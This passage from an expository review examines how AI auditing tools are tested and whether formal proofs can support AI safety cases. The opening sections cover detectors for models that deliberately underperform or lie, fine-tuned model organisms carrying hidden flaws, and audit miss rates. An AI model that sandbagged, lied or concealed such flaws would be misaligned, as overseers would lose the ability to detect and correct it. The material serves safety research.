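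*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a detector meant to catch models that underperform on purpose. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when all the text came from the same model, because it had learned to tell which model wrote the text. Like the specialised SAT solver that failed on a shuffled formula, it relied on a regularity unrelated to the question it was meant to answer.

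Labels for unplanted lies are less reliable than labels for planted habits. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. A detector that matched the revised labels would have scored about 75% against the original ones. These tests avoid the artefacts of fine-tuning, but they still have the problem of role-play, because many of the situations were staged and in some the instructions told the model to lie.

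*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits in which an auditing model continues public coding sessions for several turns. The sessions are realistic but have no labels for misbehaviour, so people can confirm the flaws an audit finds but don't know how many it missed.

Realism matters because companies already report the results of automated audits when they release a model. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), 95% of Petri's audit conversations in one comparison were judged less realistic than matching conversations from actual use. Revising the auditor's actions made audits more realistic, but the revised audits revealed less concerning behaviour than a baseline with the same computing budget. This could mean that the contrived audits had exaggerated the models' faults,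 or that the realistic ones gave the models fewer chances to show them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models had no known flaws to count.

### The case for planted flaws

Defenders of model organisms can therefore argue that planted flaws are the only source of ground truth. Human experts can play auditing games, searching a model for a flaw that others have planted, but they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an automated agent can repeat an investigation hundreds of times with different tools. Without a benchmark with planted flaws, they couldn't have shown that steering towards honesty makes their agent worse.

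This argument is strong for behaviours that researchers can observe, such as flattery or invented citations. It is weaker for lies, because training a model to make a statement doesn't guarantee that it holds the belief that would make the statement a lie. In both cases, ground truth shows whether the tool was right about the test model, but not whether that model resembles the one the auditor wants to check.

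Better designs can reduce the second uncertainty. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models from many recipes while keeping the strength of the behaviour equal. Control models also help, because they let testers count false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of its five model organisms with a control trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers. However, all five model organisms are small fine-tuned versions of the same model, so they cover only a narrow range of the ways a flaw could arise.

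Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 51.3% of flaws, as on the easiest group in AuditBench, it misses 49, and about 5% of the models it clears are flawed. If it finds 22.2%, as on the hardest group, it misses 78, and about 8% of the models it clears are flawed, compared with 10% of all models before the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best approximates future models, and a real flaw could be harder to find than those in any of the groups.

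## Can formal proof support the safety case for a new AI system?

When a statistical audit finds no flaw, the model may be sound or the flaw may be hard to find. A proof would establish whether the model has the specific property it covers. Some researchers therefore want proofs in the safety case for powerful AI systems, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Including a proof requires someone to finish one about a system nobody has checked before.

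### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails.

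One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the original and to lack certain kinds of security hole. The world model describes the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier can check each translated program without analysing the language model that wrote it. Another of their examples, a household robot, is harder to verify because it acts continuously among people. A verifier would have to cover its whole controller or approve each action in time.

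Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They put ordinary testing at level 1 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. They acknowledge that proofs currently impose "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of software, because they take so much expert labour. They also expect "immense computational complexity" if the world model has to follow from the laws of physics.

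An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods, which also gives the verifier less to check.

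Some proponents of formal verification expect each new system to be much easier to verify once researchers have good specifications and scalable verifiers. Developers can reuse a specification, but a verifier that is fast on one system may be slow on the next. ReluSplitter made one network take about 150 times as long to verify without changing any of its outputs. A new AI system would usually differ from its predecessor much more than that modified network differed from the original.

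### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal guarantees of safety are out of reach in the near term. Most of the objections concern the model of the world that a proof would rely on. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but the most serious threats involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

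Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but doubts that it will soon help enough with modelling. A faster verifier would not solve the modelling problem. Modelling does affect speed, though, because every true/false variable in a world model can double the number of states. A rough model may be quick to check but leave out the harm that matters.

Dickson also points to the lack of examples. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, companies would probably have them. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, responded in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong. Omohundro agreed that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult to use, but expected AI to make proofs much cheaper.

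Omohundro also replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This is the reasoning behind training networks for stable neurons, and it is a good answer to worst-case theorems. But it makes a verifier's past speed useful evidence only for systems built in the same way. Its record on networks designed for it is weak evidence of how it would perform on a language model that a company trained only for ability.

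Another participant accepted that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the same program might send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. Omohundro's stated aim was to protect software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI, which is narrower than proving an AI system safe.

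A critical reply to Dickson makes a similar point about biology. Proving that a DNA sequence can never hurt anyone may be impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. A verifier is far more likely to finish that check, though it does not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

### How large a language model verifiers can handle

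Nobody can verify a language model by trying every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, a sound verifier with access only to the model's outputs would have to try them all. A verifier that uses the model's weights can check many inputs at once, but only if the set of inputs has a convenient mathematical form.

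A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when all these numbers change slightly. They used the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and knew of no earlier check of a complete model of this size.

The permitted changes of 0.001 to 0.002 were too small to turn one token into another, since they were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. The checked region therefore contains the original prompt but no other text that a user could type. A successful check shows only that the model is stable around that one prompt.

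The result is also not a strict proof. For checks of the whole model, Zhang and colleagues estimated one source of error from samples and doubled the estimate as a safety margin. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, 150 of them for GPT-2, and found none. This is good evidence for the estimate, but a sound verifier needs an error limit that holds for every input in the region.

They also tested a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, but only on an internal property. They checked whether an early-layer attention head, which determines how much each token draws on the others, keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The verifier certified 41.1% of cases, while a search found no violation in 90.9%, so about half remained undecided.

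*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used larger changes but checked one layer at a time. It studied the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model, so that people can read the model's activity as a short list of concepts. In the paper's example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main concepts from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. An auditor relying on the list could have let a dangerous request through.

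Researchers used a verifier to prove a limit on how far stand-ins for GPT-2's layers can differ from the originals when words are replaced with synonyms. Training a stand-in with verification in mind cut the verified limit for one layer by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the stand-in's 20 most active concepts. This may be partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to synonyms, as a single substitution changed its next token 21% of the time.

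To build a proof about the whole model, a verifier has to show that every output of one layer falls within the range it checked for the next. Ladner and Althoff instead estimated each layer's range from sample inputs, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For one GPT-2 layer, the range they could verify was about five times too small to connect the layer with its neighbour.

Memory is also a limit, because the usual programs for calculating bounds keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from AI training to spread the matrices over several processors. This allows larger networks, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases to split.

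GPT-2 is about as large as VGGNet16, the image classifier for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties. In both cases, the verifiers could handle a model of that size partly because the inputs could change very little. Neither result is evidence that a verifier would finish checking a property that covers every prompt a user might send.

### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues mention the alternative of extracting an understandable algorithm from a network and proving it safe. Tegmark describes a toy example in *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers applied an automated method to a network that had learned to add, and the method produced Python code for the algorithm it extracted. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

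With larger networks, researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied such searches in plain layered networks and proved that many of the questions researchers want to ask are intractable.

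One such question is whether some circuit with at most k neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible circuits, and the problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking one proposal becomes a verification problem. Many of these questions stay hard even when the network or circuit is restricted or an approximate answer is enough.

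Less ambitious questions are tractable. For example, a researcher can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces an output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without:

1. List the neurons in any order. With all of them present the output is right, and with none of them it is wrong.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test the network.
3. If the output is still right, remove more neurons. If it is wrong, put some back.
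4. Continue halving the range until removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong.

This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of unnecessary neurons, so it may not help anyone understand the network. Finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another is also tractable, because a researcher can run the network on both sets and compare.

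These theorems, like the NP-completeness of SAT, leave open how hard the search is in the networks people train. Those networks may have structure that makes small circuits easy to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding circuits with provable guarantees, and Ladner and Althoff describe it as work on vision models. Success on vision models would be weak evidence about language models, and weaker still about a network whose builder wanted to hide a circuit.

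### Making the developer supply the proof

A user would not need to predict a verifier's speed if the developer had to supply the proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. They note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check proofs, so people need to trust only that small program. The developer could use an untrusted AI system to find the proof.

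Hooker's four-clause formula shows how this works for SAT. A solver can prove that the formula is unsatisfiable by listing two learned clauses: (not x₁), and then the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The checker tests each line by assuming that it is false and following the consequences:

- If (not x₁) is false, x₁ is true. The third clause then forces x₂ to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. This contradiction justifies the line.
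- With x₁ now known to be false, the first clause forces x₂ to be true, which makes the second clause false. This justifies the empty clause.

Checking a proof doesn't require guessing values or choosing which clause to try next. The checker does a limited amount of work for each line, and the user can see the proof's length before starting.

Neural network verifiers can produce similar certificates, and Omri Isac and colleagues described a method for one verifier, Marabou, in 2022. For the earlier network that computes the absolute value of x, the certificate would list the two cases, x at least 0 and x below 0, and the inequalities to combine in each to rule out a violation. A certificate for a larger network does the same for every case the verifier split the problem into, so a proof that needed a billion cases would have a certificate with about a billion parts.

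Requiring developers to supply a proof doesn't remove the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no proof system gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof. If they are right, some true properties of neural networks have no short proofs either, because a network can encode any formula. As with eBPF programs, rejecting every system that lacks a proof is practical only if honest developers can usually find one.

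### Proofs found by AI

AI systems are making proofs easier to find. Many write their proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics and software in which a small program checks every step. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to match human PhDs at proving theorems by 2026, and it has.

AI systems also write proofs about software. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes AI agents that use Lean and another verification tool, VerCors, to check AI-written programs for graphics processors. The agents found programs that passed ordinary tests but gave wrong results. The proofs account for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, but they apply only to inputs that meet stated conditions, and they treat functions such as the exponential as unknown.

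A user has to check what a proof assumes as well as whether its steps are valid. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" or add a new assumption as an axiom. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* therefore requires an audit that rejects skipped steps and lists every assumption outside a small trusted set. Its certificates cover the ordinary software around a language model "rather than the model itself".

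Progress in mathematics is only limited evidence about how well AI systems can be verified. People usually choose theorems and write programs for reasons they can explain, and a proof can follow those reasons. A trained network may have a property only because millions of weights happen to combine in the right way, and then there may be no proof much shorter than a list of cases. An AI system's record of proving theorems is also a benchmark result, so, like a SAT solver's record, it may not predict performance on new kinds of problem. If the system does badly on them, a proof checker will still reject its invalid proofs but can't supply valid ones.

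*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety. Verified software would give a dangerous AI system fewer security holes to exploit, but it would not show whether the system is dangerous.

### Long proofs and wrong specifications

Even when a proof exists, it can be inconveniently long. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, which would take more than two days just to read at one gigabyte per second. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild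 the full proof.

That question was easy to state exactly, but specifications for neural networks are often less clear. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. An engineer usually cares about realistic inputs, such as photographs of roads, but nobody has a precise definition of a realistic photograph. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image, so a proof can succeed without covering the photographs the network will be given in use.

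Writing the specification down can introduce mistakes too. In VNN-LIB, the standard format for these properties, a robustness requirement that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines. The format also lacked a formal definition of what its statements mean, so users could not easily check that they had written what they intended. According to Ladner and colleagues, a new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and stricter rules.

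Because of rounding, a proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software used to check counterexamples in the 2026 competition, but they acknowledge borderline cases could still give different results elsewhere.

Dickson also points out that a chatbot user who receives a proof over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the model that the proof describes. Cryptographic proofs can help because they let a company show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system called zkGPT that produces such a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. The proof is only about 101 kilobytes long, but the method does not yet handle long answers.

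*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends the idea to a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the computation. These proofs establish which model ran, but a model with a hidden flaw would pass as easily as a sound one.
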